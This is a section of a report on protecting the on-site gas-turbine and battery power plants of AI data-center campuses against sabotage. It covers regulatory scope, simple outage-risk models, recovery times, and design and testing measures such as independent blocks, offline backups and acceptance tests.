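The best argument for extending the CIP standards is that E2 is based on the wrong flow of power, the amount a plant supplies to the grid. If a 500 MW plant trips while the campus stays connected and keeps computing, the campus suddenly draws up to 500 MW more from the grid. For the grid operator, this is much like losing a 500 MW power station, which would normally have to meet the standards.

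Several similar plants could also fail together. In the proceeding that led to Order No. 918, all the commenters generally agreed that a coordinated attack on many low-impact sites through remote access was a risk to the whole system. Campuses with the same turbine controls and vendor could present a similar risk. A contract between one landlord and one tenant does not protect the neighbors.

Supporters of regulation also argue that it doesn't have to slow construction. Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, points to Texas, where the first sites built to the new ride-through standard were about to open in November. Cooper runs ON.energy, which sells power equipment to data centers and could gain from such rules. The evidence is early and concerns electrical performance, not cybersecurity.

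The most common objection is cost. Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* warns of the compliance work and a substantial risk of enforcement by FERC, whose fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. Another objection is that owners already have a strong incentive to protect their plants, because outages are expensive. This is a good argument for a company that owns both the plant and the computers, but a weaker one for a lessor or vendor whose contract limits its liability.

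Delay is a more serious problem. A NERC review recommended the new low-impact controls in October 2022, NERC filed the standard in December 2024, and FERC approved it in March 2026. That took almost three and a half years, and owners get more time to comply. A site with trailer-mounted turbines could replace its whole fleet several times in that period. NERC moved much faster on computing loads, partly because it left the most difficult technical requirements for later.

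Critics also worry that owners will do little more than the standard requires. In the same proceeding, Tammer Haddad argued that the standard focuses on detecting intruders without requiring an adequate response, and Michael Ravnitzky wanted it to require response deadlines and separation between networks. FERC declined to add these requirements, noting that owners must already have incident response plans. But a plant can have a written plan and still lack the trained staff and clean software copies needed to restart a turbine.

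A narrow extension seems better justified than applying every CIP standard to every campus. FERC and NERC could apply the low-impact rules to any grid-connected plant whose sudden loss would increase the site's imports by more than 75 MVA. The hypothetical Ohio plant would then have to secure its remote access even if the site only imported power. A permanently islanded campus would still be exempt, so its customers would have to get the same protections through their contracts.

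## Estimating whether on-site power raises or lowers the risk

A campus with its own power plant has more controls to attack than a grid-only campus, but it can still be less likely to lose power. The number of controls is a poor guide to the chance of an outage because the effect of an attack depends on which control is hit. A fleet of 66 turbines adds 66 turbine controllers, but if the fleet has five spare units, as in the earlier example, disabling one of those controllers stops no computers. A bad command from the single site controller could stop the whole campus.

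Recovery time is a separate question. Two campuses may be equally likely to have an outage, but one might recover within hours while the other waits years for a new turbine. Some safeguards, such as sensitive trips, prevent the damage that takes longest to repair but cause more frequent outages.

### A hypothetical comparison

Let g be the chance that an attack disables the grid supply in a given year, and s the same chance for the on-site supply. Let c be the chance that an attack disables controls the two supplies share, such as the site controller. At a campus with no grid connection, c is the chance that an attack disables the plant-wide controls that can stop every turbine at once.

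Suppose g is 2%, s is 5% and c is 1%. These numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. The calculation leaves out standby diesel generators and assumes the three kinds of attack are independent.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of a disabling attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid only | g | 2% |
| Either supply can carry the site | c + (1 − c)gs | 1.1% |
| The site needs both supplies | 1 − (1 − g)(1 − s)(1 − c) | 7.8% |
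| Off-grid | 1 − (1 − s)(1 − c) | about 6% |

In the second row, the campus loses power if an attack disables the shared controls or if separate attacks disable both supplies. The chance that separate attacks disable both is 2% × 5%, or 0.1%, so the shared controls account for almost all of the 1.1% chance of losing power.

In the third row, the campus keeps full power only if the grid supply, the plant and the shared controls all survive:

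98% × 95% × 99% ≈ 92.2%

That leaves a 7.8% chance of an outage. The second and third rows can describe the same turbines, batteries and software. The risk is seven times higher in the third because the campus needs both supplies to keep running.

### When a second supply helps

A plant that can carry the whole site lowers the risk if c + (1 − c)gs is less than g. Rearranging gives:

c < g(1 − s) ÷ (1 − gs)

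When g and s are small, the last term is close to 1, so the condition is roughly c < g(1 − s). With the invented inputs, the backup helps as long as the chance of losing the shared controls is below about 1.9%.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Grid only | Either can carry the site | Needs both | Off-grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2% | 1.1% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
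| c falls to 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% | 7.0% | 5.1% |
| c rises to 3% | 2% | 3.1% | 9.7% | 7.9% |
| s rises to 20% | 2% | 1.4% | 22.4% | 20.8% |
| g falls to 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| g rises to 10% | 10% | 1.5% | 15.4% | 6.0% |

Making the on-site plant four times easier to disable barely raises the risk if the plant is a true backup, but nearly triples it if the campus needs both supplies. An owner with a backup plant should therefore worry most about the shared controls, while an owner who depends on the plant has to protect all of it.

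The last two rows show that the effect of on-site power depends heavily on how secure the grid supply is. If the grid supply is already very secure, adding a plant can double the risk, because the shared controls become the weakest part of the system. Even an off-grid campus can be safer than a grid-only one when the grid supply is easy to attack.

Nobody has enough data on sabotage to measure g, s or c for an actual campus. An assessor can still apply the condition by judging whether an attacker would find it easier to disable the shared controls or the grid supply. If the shared controls look easier to disable, the backup is probably adding risk.

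### Where the simple model can mislead

The weakest assumption is that the two supplies fail independently. An attacker who wants to shut down a campus has a reason to disable both, so the relevant figure is the chance that the plant fails when the grid supply is down. If that chance is 50% instead of 5%, the risk with a backup rises from 1.1% to 2.0%, about the same as the risk with no on-site plant.

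The model can overstate the risk because it ignores timing. Multiplying g by s gives the chance of losing both supplies at some point in the same year, but the campus loses power only if the two outages overlap. Two three-day outages at random times in the same year would overlap less than 2% of the time. But if a backup plant is out for repair for a whole year, any attack on the grid supply during that year stops the computers, much as it would at a grid-only campus.

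Diesel generators that can power the whole site would reduce all four results in the first table by the same proportion, as long as an attack on the other supplies can't also stop them. If they work nine times out of ten, the grid-only risk falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the risk with a backup plant falls from 1.1% to 0.11%. But if the shared controls can also stop the diesels, the risk with a backup plant stays at about 1%, five times the 0.2% risk with only the grid and diesels. Connecting the diesels to a new site controller could therefore increase the risk by more than the turbines reduce it.

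The model also treats every outage as total. A 1,000 MW campus might get 600 MW from the grid and 600 MW from its own plant. It needs both supplies to run at full load, so with the starting inputs it has a 7.8% chance of losing some computing. In most of those cases it loses only one supply and has to shed 400 MW. The chance of losing everything is 1.1%, the same as if either supply could power the whole site. The difference matters to customers whose jobs would be shed first. The 1.1% figure holds only if the load shedding works.

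The baseline, the grid-only row, assumes that enough grid power is available, but many developers build on-site plants because it isn't. A campus that can get only 600 MW from its utility can't run 1,000 MW of computers on grid power alone. Its developer can build a smaller campus, wait for more grid power, or generate the rest on site and accept more exposure to sabotage. Comparing the risks in the model doesn't settle whether the extra computing is worth that exposure.

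### Colossus 2 before and after its grid connection

In May 2026, Colossus 2 had no utility power, so it counts as an off-grid campus in this model. If xAI was right that month that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines, then the turbines were a necessary power supply, regardless of what the company called them.

The company repeated the point in August, warning in court papers that without power from the plant, its Grok models "would largely cease to function" (quoted in Benzinga's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown*, 2026). xAI was trying to stop an injunction, so it had a reason to stress the harm, but the lack of utility power supports its account. The statements are about losing the whole plant, so they don't show that the campus needed every turbine.

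The campus has since joined the TVA grid. The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* confirmed the connection on November 30, and Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported the next day that power was flowing. TVA welcomed SpaceX in a public post that mentioned large-scale battery storage on site.

This rules out the off-grid formula, but it is unclear which of the other two now fits. The lower-risk formula applies only if each supply can carry the site alone. Musk said the link would provide "additional" power, which suggests the campus will use it on top of the turbines. According to Focal News, TVA and SpaceX did not immediately answer questions about the terms or the expected peak load.

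The answer could also change if the owner adds computers without adding power equipment. If the link does deliver almost a gigawatt, it might power nearly all of the computing equipment that Epoch AI counted in June, but only about two-thirds of what Epoch AI projects for early 2027. A backup can therefore become a necessary supply, and an owner who planned for the lower risk may not notice.

A grid connection may also come with conditions. In 2024, Jeff Lyash, then TVA's chief executive, said xAI had committed to installing Megapacks at its first Memphis campus and showing that it could cut its load within 30 minutes of a request (LPM, 2024). It is not public whether Colossus 2 has a similar obligation. If it does, the campus would need its batteries and turbines whenever TVA made such a request, unless it slowed its computers. These requests are most likely in extreme weather, when the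 turbines may also be under strain.

Either the grid or the turbines could be the main supply. Hardiman's *TVA likely to be backup power for xAI* reports that Doug McGowen, who runs the Memphis utility, thought TVA might not provide much of xAI's power. The formula gives the same result whichever supply is the backup, as long as each can carry the full load, but the choice affects the inputs. Turbines that run all day are exposed all day, while idle turbines may have faults that staff discover only when they need the power.

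The connection can also help with problems other than sabotage. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the lawsuit over the turbines is going ahead. If a court ordered the company to stop some of the turbines, the campus would now have another source of power.

### How long recovery takes

An attack can cause the same initial blackout whether it trips a plant, wipes its controllers or destroys its equipment. The table gives engineering judgments of what happens next at a plant with trained staff.

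| Damage | Main work before power returns | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Trip, with equipment and software intact | Find the cause, clear the faults, restart in stages | Hours for one turbine; up to a few days for a whole campus |
| Wiped or altered controllers | Remove the intruder, restore trusted software and settings, test the protection | Days with good backups; weeks without them |
| Destroyed turbine, generator or large transformer | Find, deliver, install and test a replacement | Months if a spare exists; years if the factory has to build one |

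A trip takes longer to fix if staff suspect sabotage or need a black start.

There is little evidence on recovery from wiped controllers. The smaller Polish heat plant recovered quickly. The American power plant hit by a virus in 2012 restarted about three weeks late, but the virus had infected its computers, not wiped its controllers. Neither case involved dozens of turbines from several makers. A campus with a mixed fleet may have to repeat the recovery work for each type of controller, and the few specialists who know an older model may be busy elsewhere, especially if the same attack hit other sites.

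Destroyed turbines are the hardest to replace because manufacturers are selling them faster than they can build them. Siemens Energy's lead times were three years or more in August (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). In July, GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

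Manufacturers are adding capacity, and another supplier, Ansaldo Energia, is returning to the U.S. market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). But the shortage may last a long time, because Siemens Energy expects that demand could stay high through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

These are waiting times for new orders, so they are a reasonable worst case and may be too long for the small turbines at many AI campuses. Owners can often replace an aeroderivative engine as a unit, and some can lease a spare. Trailer-mounted turbines can arrive even faster. Cleanview recorded 19 more of them, totaling about 500 MW, at the plant serving Colossus 2 between March and May 2026. A rich buyer can evidently get some turbines within months, if other owners are willing to part with them and the air permits allow it. Replacing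 a gigawatt of turbines at once would be much harder.

Large transformers can take almost as long to arrive as turbines. Fox-Penner and colleagues reported delivery times of up to 36 months. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer production by 50%, but only by 2030. A grid-only campus has this problem too, since it can't run without the transformers in its substation. An on-site plant could keep some of the computers running during the wait if its power doesn't pass through the damaged transformer.

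Rare damage can matter more than common trips. Suppose a campus that depends on its plant has these yearly risks, again with invented numbers:

- a 5% chance of a one-day trip, or 0.05 days of expected downtime
- a 1% chance of losing its controllers for 21 days, or 0.21 days
- a 0.1% chance of damage that takes three years to repair, or 1.1 days

The rarest event accounts for about four-fifths of the expected downtime. If the owner could replace the damaged equipment in six months, that event's contribution would fall to about 0.18 days. In this example, shortening the longest repair reduces expected downtime more than preventing every trip would. But the result depends heavily on the 0.1% probability assigned to the rarest event, which is also the hardest figure to estimate.

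Backup targets for data centers mostly cover the shortest outages. Simonovich and Beato's *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure* gives the usual goal as at least 12 hours of backup power and water. That may be long enough to restart the on-site plant after a simple trip, but probably not to rebuild wiped controllers. If the campus needs the plant, the backup should last as long as a realistic recovery, or the owner should accept in advance that some computing will stop.

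### The resilience case and the exposure case

Supporters of local power argue that spreading generation over many sites makes a country harder to black out. *Surfing the Wave* (Stockton, 2025), a study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, makes this case for the American grid. An attacker would have to disable many more targets, which complicates planning. Grid-forming batteries could also help restart the grid and return power sooner to hospitals and military bases. The study adds that an enemy may not attack if it expects to achieve little.

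Simonovich and Beato argue that a campus can remove single points of failure by using several energy sources and sets of identical equipment. Simonovich runs industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, which sells gas turbines and so gains if data centers build their own plants. Still, the argument is sound for ordinary breakdowns, and they also warn that on-site plants need careful configuration and constant monitoring.

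On-site power may also raise the risk, because each new plant is another system to break into, often with weaker security than a utility's. Stockton also warns that attackers who find a flaw shared by many small power sources could stop them all at once across several regions. Most US states have no mandatory cybersecurity rules for such sources, Stockton finds, and the grid is changing fastest where its security is weakest. Stockton recommends securing the new equipment, since removing it would be impractical.

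The two sides disagree mainly about whether the plants would fail independently. Take ten plants, each with a 5% yearly chance that an attack disables it. If the attacks are independent, the results are:

- at least one plant goes down: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%
- all ten go down in the same year: 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion

Ten plants are dangerous when judged by the number of incidents, but extremely safe when judged by the chance of a total blackout. If there is also a 1% chance that a single flaw or vendor account disables all ten, the chance of at least one failure hardly changes, but the chance of losing everything rises from almost nothing to 1%. The resilience argument therefore depends on keeping that shared risk small.

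For the same reason, a spare with a different controller, or one that staff can run by hand, protects better against sabotage than an identical spare.

Stockton's argument also applies better to a country than to one campus, because it is largely about solar panels and batteries spread across the country. A campus plant makes the country's power generation more dispersed, but all of the plant's turbines may be behind one fence, on one gas supply and under one plant controller. An attacker who wants to stop that campus doesn't have to find dozens of scattered targets.

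If a company has several campuses on the same regional grid, the grid is a common cause of failure, and giving each campus its own plant reduces that risk. But if all the plants use the same turbine controls and the same vendor's remote service, they share a new common cause of failure. Separate plants reduce the risk most when they differ in the parts an attacker could reach remotely, even if they burn the same fuel and look alike.

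## Reducing the exposure and testing the result

An owner who wants to lower the risk of sabotage should start with the damage that would be hardest to recover from rather than a long list of software flaws, because fixing most of those flaws may not change the worst thing an intruder could do. After deciding which outcomes the campus can't accept, the owner can remove unneeded functions, add physical limits, divide the plant, restrict access, and prepare staff to run and rebuild it by hand.

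Workplace safety engineers use a similar order, called the hierarchy of controls. They prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it, and they treat protective equipment as the last resort. O'Brien applies this hierarchy to battery cybersecurity and treats attack detection as the equivalent of protective equipment.

### Choosing the outcomes that must not happen

Idaho National Laboratory developed a method for this called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE). Idaho National Laboratory starts from the assumption that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. The method has four steps, which Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* describes:

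1. Choose the vital operations that must not fail and the attacks that threaten them.
2. Map the systems that those operations depend on.
3. Work out what an attacker would have to reach and know to do the most harm.
4. Remove or interrupt the digital routes to that harm.

The list of unacceptable outcomes for an AI campus can be short. It would probably include deaths or injuries, the destruction of equipment that takes years to replace, and the loss of the whole campus for longer than its customers can tolerate. A single turbine trip doesn't belong on it. The owner should set numerical limits, such as how many megawatts the campus can lose at once and for how many days, because "a serious outage" is too vague for engineers to design for.

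Accident records can make these outcomes look milder than they would be in an attack. *Application of Cyber-Informed Engineering for Protecting BESS* (Stewart, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study of battery energy storage systems, rated the consequences of a real event in which equipment operated incorrectly after grid faults, first as it happened and then as if an attacker had caused it. The attack scenario rated worse on outage length, number of systems affected and the owner's confidence in the restored equipment. An attacker may interfere with repairs or disable protection that would have worked in an accident.

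Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1-4 Reference Document* (2023) calls the full method "a considerable undertaking". *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and Smith, 2025) describes a process that a team can apply to one function at a time. The process uses cyber-informed engineering (CIE), the laboratory's broader set of design principles. The team lists the measurements, settings and commands that the function uses and writes down its sequence of operation. For each step, it asks what would happen if someone blocked or falsified the data, sent a wrong command or altered a calculation. Only the steps that could lead to unacceptable harm need detailed study.

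In a sample analysis by Lampe and colleagues, the owner decides that the worst acceptable outcome is losing the battery and on-site controls and running on utility power alone. A campus with a full grid connection could make the same choice, but one that needs its turbines can't and has to rely more on the measures below.

Stewart and colleagues rate sample safeguards for a battery. Their ratings are judgments, but they suggest that some of the most useful safeguards are fairly cheap.

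| Safeguard | Effect | Relative cost | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document which functions and maintenance tasks rely on digital devices | High | Lower | Easy |
| Find backup sources for critical inputs | High | Lower | Moderate |
| Monitor commands and settings sent to the battery controller and inverter | High | Lower | Moderate |
| Give each critical function two independent defenses, one engineered and one digital | High | Higher | Moderate |
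| Limit how fast the battery's power can change | High | Higher | Moderate |
| Remove a direct cellular link to the vendor, or the battery controller's authority over cooling | Moderate | Lower | Easy |
| Train staff to respond to warning signs | Moderate | Lower | Moderate |

### Removing unnecessary functions

Removing a function from the equipment prevents an intruder from misusing it. Equipment often comes with features the owner never uses, and hiding one from the operator's screen doesn't keep an intruder from using it. For example, the owner could remove the battery controller's authority over the cooling system, so that the cooling responds only to its own temperature readings. The cooling then can't prepare for a heavy discharge, which may make it slightly less efficient.

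Lampe and colleagues note that a site can island after an unexpected outage without the network links that planned islanding requires. An owner who gives up planned islanding may lose some savings on electricity, but gets a plant with fewer connections to the rest of the campus.

The main danger is removing a function that the site seldom uses but badly needs, such as black start. Engineers should therefore repeat the relevant acceptance tests after each removal. If they can't remove a risky function, they may be able to block its commands or set an alarm for whenever it is used.

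### Physical limits that software can't override

Lampe and colleagues give the example of a thermostat on or near a battery module, set slightly above the temperature limit in the battery management system (BMS). If the BMS fails to disconnect an overheating module, the thermostat signals the module's contactor, an electrically operated switch, without using the network.

The thermostat prevents one false setting from leaving an overheated module in service. It requires extra hardware and regular inspections, since its setting has to suit both the season and the current BMS limit. If the setting is too low, the thermostat will disconnect healthy modules on hot days. The thermostat and the BMS also act through the same contactor, so the rack needs another way to disconnect if that contactor sticks closed.

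Stewart and colleagues propose limiting how fast a grid battery's power can change. Such a limit is harder to set at an AI campus, where the battery may have to react almost instantly to smooth load swings. A tight limit would prevent that response, while a loose one would let some harmful commands through. Engineers should base the limit on recordings of the site's real load and review it when the computing changes.

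### Dividing the plant into independent blocks

An independent block has its own generators, battery, controller and breakers, so it can keep running when other blocks stop. This limits how much power a site can lose to one failure. In Data Center Frontier's *Power First* (2026), a report on an industry panel, Yuval Bachar of the data center company EdgeCloudLink recommends isolated blocks for smaller sites and says very large campuses may in effect build a single power station. A large campus can also use blocks, but it has to pay for more controllers and more spare capacity.

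A shared network can undo physical separation, as it does at some wind farms. *Attack Surface of Wind Energy Technologies in the United States* (Freeman, Kress-Weitenhagen and colleagues, 2024) describes plants that link groups of turbines on one network to make communications more resilient and simplify operations. The same links let an intruder move through the whole plant. Fox-Penner and colleagues find a similar weakness in many batteries, which suppliers deliver with "flat" networks where any device can communicate with any other.

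Blocks can also lose their independence after the plant opens. An engineer may add a temporary link to fix a fault and leave it in place, or a vendor may send one update to every block on the same night. The owner should update one block first and wait before updating the rest, although this leaves known flaws in the other blocks for longer.

### Restricting access

Besides choosing a type of access for each vendor, the owner should give every user a separate account with only the permissions the job requires. Fox-Penner and colleagues also recommend dedicated engineering computers for remote work. These rules make stolen passwords less useful, but they slow urgent repairs and require someone to review the accounts. They often fail because of exceptions, such as a shared emergency password or a contractor's account that stays active after the contract ends.

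Lampe and colleagues include a network disconnect within reach of operators, who can use it to isolate the on-site power system after an intrusion. The disconnect protects the campus only if the plant can run safely without that network or the campus can switch to utility power.

Design documents need protection too. Stewart and colleagues warn that procurement papers, job advertisements and publicity about a new plant can reveal details useful to an attacker. At the largest AI campuses, permits and satellite images have already made the turbine models public. Owners should probably assume that attackers know the models and concentrate on protecting settings, network diagrams and passwords.

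### Manual operation, backups and spares

Manual operation lets a campus keep some power when staff no longer trust the automatic controls. Stewart and colleagues recommend planning reduced operating modes in advance, each with its own trigger, procedures and training. At an AI campus, manual operation probably means holding the computers at a low, steady load, since people can't adjust turbines by hand as fast as a training job changes its power use.

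The main drawback of manual operation is the number of staff it requires. A crew that can supervise 40 turbines running automatically may be able to run only a few by hand, so the owner should decide which blocks come first. Manual operation can also depend on software without anyone realizing it. For example, a button on a control panel may only send a request to the controller that staff are trying to avoid.

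Trusted backups speed up recovery after an intruder wipes or alters controllers. Stewart and colleagues recommend a "gold disk", a trusted copy of each system's latest software and logic, along with an inventory of every device's model, software version and location. Someone has to update both after each approved change. A backup is useless if it already contains the intruder's changes, so the owner should keep several dated copies offline and compare them with the maker's originals.

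Spare controllers, relays and power electronics shorten the wait for parts, but they tie up money and can go out of date in storage. According to Fox-Penner and colleagues, a battery may last 20 years while some of its computers lose vendor support within a few years. Staff should therefore install a spare now and then to check that it still works with the current software.

### What IEC 62443 and NIST SP 800-82 leave to the designer

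IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. The owner groups equipment into zones with similar security needs, controls the connections between them, and gives each zone a security level from 1 to 4 based on how capable an attacker the zone must resist. Separate parts of the series cover owners, service firms and equipment makers, so a buyer can cite the right part in each contract.

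NIST SP 800-82 is a free guide from the US standards agency. The current edition, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), adapts security practices to equipment that must also meet performance, reliability and safety requirements. NIST began revising it in January 2026 (NIST, *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, 2026), so a contract should specify the edition.

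Stewart and colleagues point to both documents as sources of digital controls, such as restricted accounts and divided networks, so an owner shouldn't have to invent them. But the documents don't specify how many megawatts one controller may command, where to put a thermostat or how many spare turbines to buy. A plant with ten independent blocks and a plant with a single controller for everything could meet the same security level.

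Cyber-informed engineering helps with those decisions, but Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* describes it as a complement to existing security standards. For example, a physical cutoff can prevent a fire, but it won't stop an intruder from switching the battery off every night.

### Acceptance tests a buyer can require

A buyer should put these tests in the purchase contract and hold back part of the payment until the plant passes. Engineers should start in simulation, preferably with the real controller connected to a simulated plant, and then test the equipment at the factory. Only qualified plant engineers should run the site tests, and they should keep all protection in service. Fox-Penner and colleagues warn that testing security controls on a working plant can cause long outages, or prove little because staff are afraid to disturb the plant.

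The tests below are based on engineering judgment. For performance measures, Lampe and colleagues point to NEMA US 80056-2024, a standard for microgrid controllers that covers functions such as islanding.

| Test | Evidence that counts as a pass | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect each vendor link, then all of them | Power, protection and local alarms keep working for an agreed period, longer than the interval between any online license checks | Yearly; after a vendor update |
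| Shut down the site controller | Each block holds a safe output or stops safely, and computing slows as planned | Yearly; after a change to the controller |
| Island and reconnect | Voltage and frequency stay within agreed limits, the right load disconnects, and the sync-check relay blocks a simulated mismatch | Yearly in simulation; on site after a change in generation, load or grid connection |
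| Restart from a blackout | Staff restore cooling and an agreed amount of computing within a set time, with no outside power | Every two years; after a change to the starting equipment |
| Restore controller software | Staff rebuild a blank spare from offline copies, and its software, settings and protection match the approved record | Twice a year on a sample; after a major update |
| Operate by hand | An ordinary night crew runs a block at steady load for a full shift, without the site controller or vendor help | Twice a year; after major staff changes |

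Test evidence should come from instruments separate from the controller under test, because an altered controller could report a false pass. An independent engineer should watch the test and keep the original recordings. Engineers can test the sync-check relay by feeding it simulated signals while the breaker is out of service. They should never test it by trying to reconnect real generators out of sync.

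The test conditions matter as much as the procedure. A plant that passes on a mild day with full batteries and every turbine available may fail on a hot day with one turbine under repair. Simulation can cover more of these cases, but Cheerla's review found no model of a specific data center that had correctly predicted a disturbance in advance. Engineers should therefore compare the simulation with recordings from the site and correct it before using it to decide whether the plant passes.

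### Detecting false measurements

Detection is useful mainly against slow or hidden changes, which can do harm for weeks without triggering a trip. Batteries could use the kind of detector O'Brien describes, which compares sensor readings with a model's predictions.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Research explores scaling up online, model-based anomaly detection* compares four such detectors on simulated stacks of 12 and 36 cells. The cumulative sum method performed best, with a detection accuracy of 99.6% and no false positives. It adds up small differences over time, so random errors tend to cancel out while a steady false offset grows until it triggers an alarm.

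Each check took at most 0.016 seconds for 12 cells and 0.091 seconds for 36, so tripling the number of cells made the check take almost six times as long. If that trend continued, checking a string of 360 cells would take more than three seconds on the same computer. Engineers could divide the string into smaller groups, but a campus battery has far more cells than the study tested.

False alarms could also become a problem at that scale. Vistra's building at Moss Landing held more than 4,500 racks. At one false alarm per rack per year, staff would get about 12 a day and might start to ignore them. The simulated result is promising, but a buyer should ask for results from a real battery over several months.

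Identifying a corrupted sensor can keep the battery in service. In *Increasing Battery Management System Resilience Following Identification of Sensor Anomalies*, Obrien, Trevizan and Rao (2023) used the cumulative sum method to identify a corrupted sensor, then switched to an estimate that ignored it. This works only if enough good sensors remain.

Comparing readings may reveal nothing if someone has altered them to agree with each other, but an independent physical measurement can help. Suppose a separate meter records that a full 100 MWh battery has delivered 60 MWh. The battery should have less than 40 MWh left, because some energy turns into heat. If the BMS reports 70 MWh left, either the meter or the BMS is wrong. Staff can also compare a turbine's fuel flow with its electrical output, or a reported temperature with a handheld thermometer reading.

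The separate instruments need their own sensors and recorder, as well as regular calibration. Otherwise, staff may blame a real warning on a faulty meter. A mismatch should normally lead to an investigation or a gradual reduction in load, not an automatic shutdown.

### A hypothetical 500 MW campus

Suppose a campus uses 500 MW and divides its computers and power plant into ten independent 50 MW blocks. Someone who compromises one block's controller can cut off 50 MW, or 10% of the campus. The owner then adds a shared controller that decides which turbines run, to save fuel. If this controller can stop any block, an attacker who compromises it can cut off the whole campus.

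| Arrangement | Most power that one compromised controller can cut off |
|---|---|
| Ten separate block controllers | 50 MW (10%) |
| Shared controller that can stop every block | 500 MW (100%) |
| Shared controller that can lower each block's output by no more than 5 MW | 10 × 5 MW = 50 MW (10%) |

The limited shared controller keeps some of the fuel savings without putting the whole campus at risk. Each block's own controller has to enforce the 5 MW limit, and the shared controller must not be able to change that limit. The limit also has to apply to the total change from a level that staff set locally. If it applied to each command separately, ten 5 MW reductions could take a block from 50 MW to zero.

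Splitting a 500 MW campus into ten separately controlled 50 MW blocks doesn't necessarily reduce the average loss. If each block's controller has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year (an invented figure), the average loss per year is 10 × 2% × 50 MW, or 10 MW. A single controller for the whole campus with the same 2% chance gives the same average, 2% × 500 MW. The ten blocks have an 18% chance of at least one incident in a year, but almost no chance of losing all 500 MW. Most owners should prefer the smaller, more frequent losses, since 450 MW of computers can keep working while one block is repaired.

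Independent blocks also need more spare turbines. With 12.5 MW turbines, each block needs four to carry its load and a fifth as a spare, so the campus needs 50. A shared plant might need only 43, including three spares, so independent blocks add seven turbines, or about 16%. The owner could avoid some of these extra turbines by linking blocks with connections that staff close by hand, but a fault could then spread between blocks while they are joined.

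The 10% figure measures only power. If one training job runs across all ten blocks, losing one block stops the whole job, because the remaining processors have to wait for the missing ones. Their power use then falls, and the battery in each of the other nine blocks has to absorb its share of the load swing. The job has to restart from a saved copy on the remaining computers. An owner who wants the full benefit should test the loss of a block with a large job running.

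### Fast construction and temporary equipment

A week's delay at this campus would cost $96 million to $115 million at the earnings Gaffney cites. That puts a lot of pressure on engineers to shorten the tests. Factory tests and simulations can avoid much of the delay because they can happen during construction, but only if the buyer orders them early enough.

Developers can also start using part of a campus while they install more generation, as Shankar Achanta of FuelCell Energy points out in Data Center Frontier's report. This brings in revenue sooner, but it puts construction crews and their laptops next to a working plant. Each new block of generation can change how the existing ones behave. The owner should keep the construction network separate, test each block before connecting it, and retest shared functions afterward.

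Temporary turbines make testing harder because the plant keeps changing. Southaven is scheduled to keep removing them until July 2027 while permanent units arrive. Each replacement can require new relay settings, software copies and staff training, so a test from three months earlier may no longer apply. Rented machines should have their own block if possible. Before connecting one, staff should compare its software with a trusted copy, change its passwords and find its outside connections. Its approval should end when the machine leaves or its controls change.

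Fox-Penner and colleagues estimate that adding security later often costs two to three times as much as including it in the original build. Network changes that let staff monitor traffic can cost almost nothing at the design stage, but $10,000 to $100,000 per location afterward. Even $100,000 is small compared with the cost of a day's outage, so time is probably a bigger obstacle than money for a large AI developer.

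If there isn't time to run every test before a deadline, engineers should first test the protections against damage that would take years to repair: overspeed trips, protection relays, sync-check relays and battery cutoffs. They can leave a vendor link disconnected until they have time to test it. Until a block has passed both its restart and manual operation tests, it can run jobs that customers can tolerate losing.
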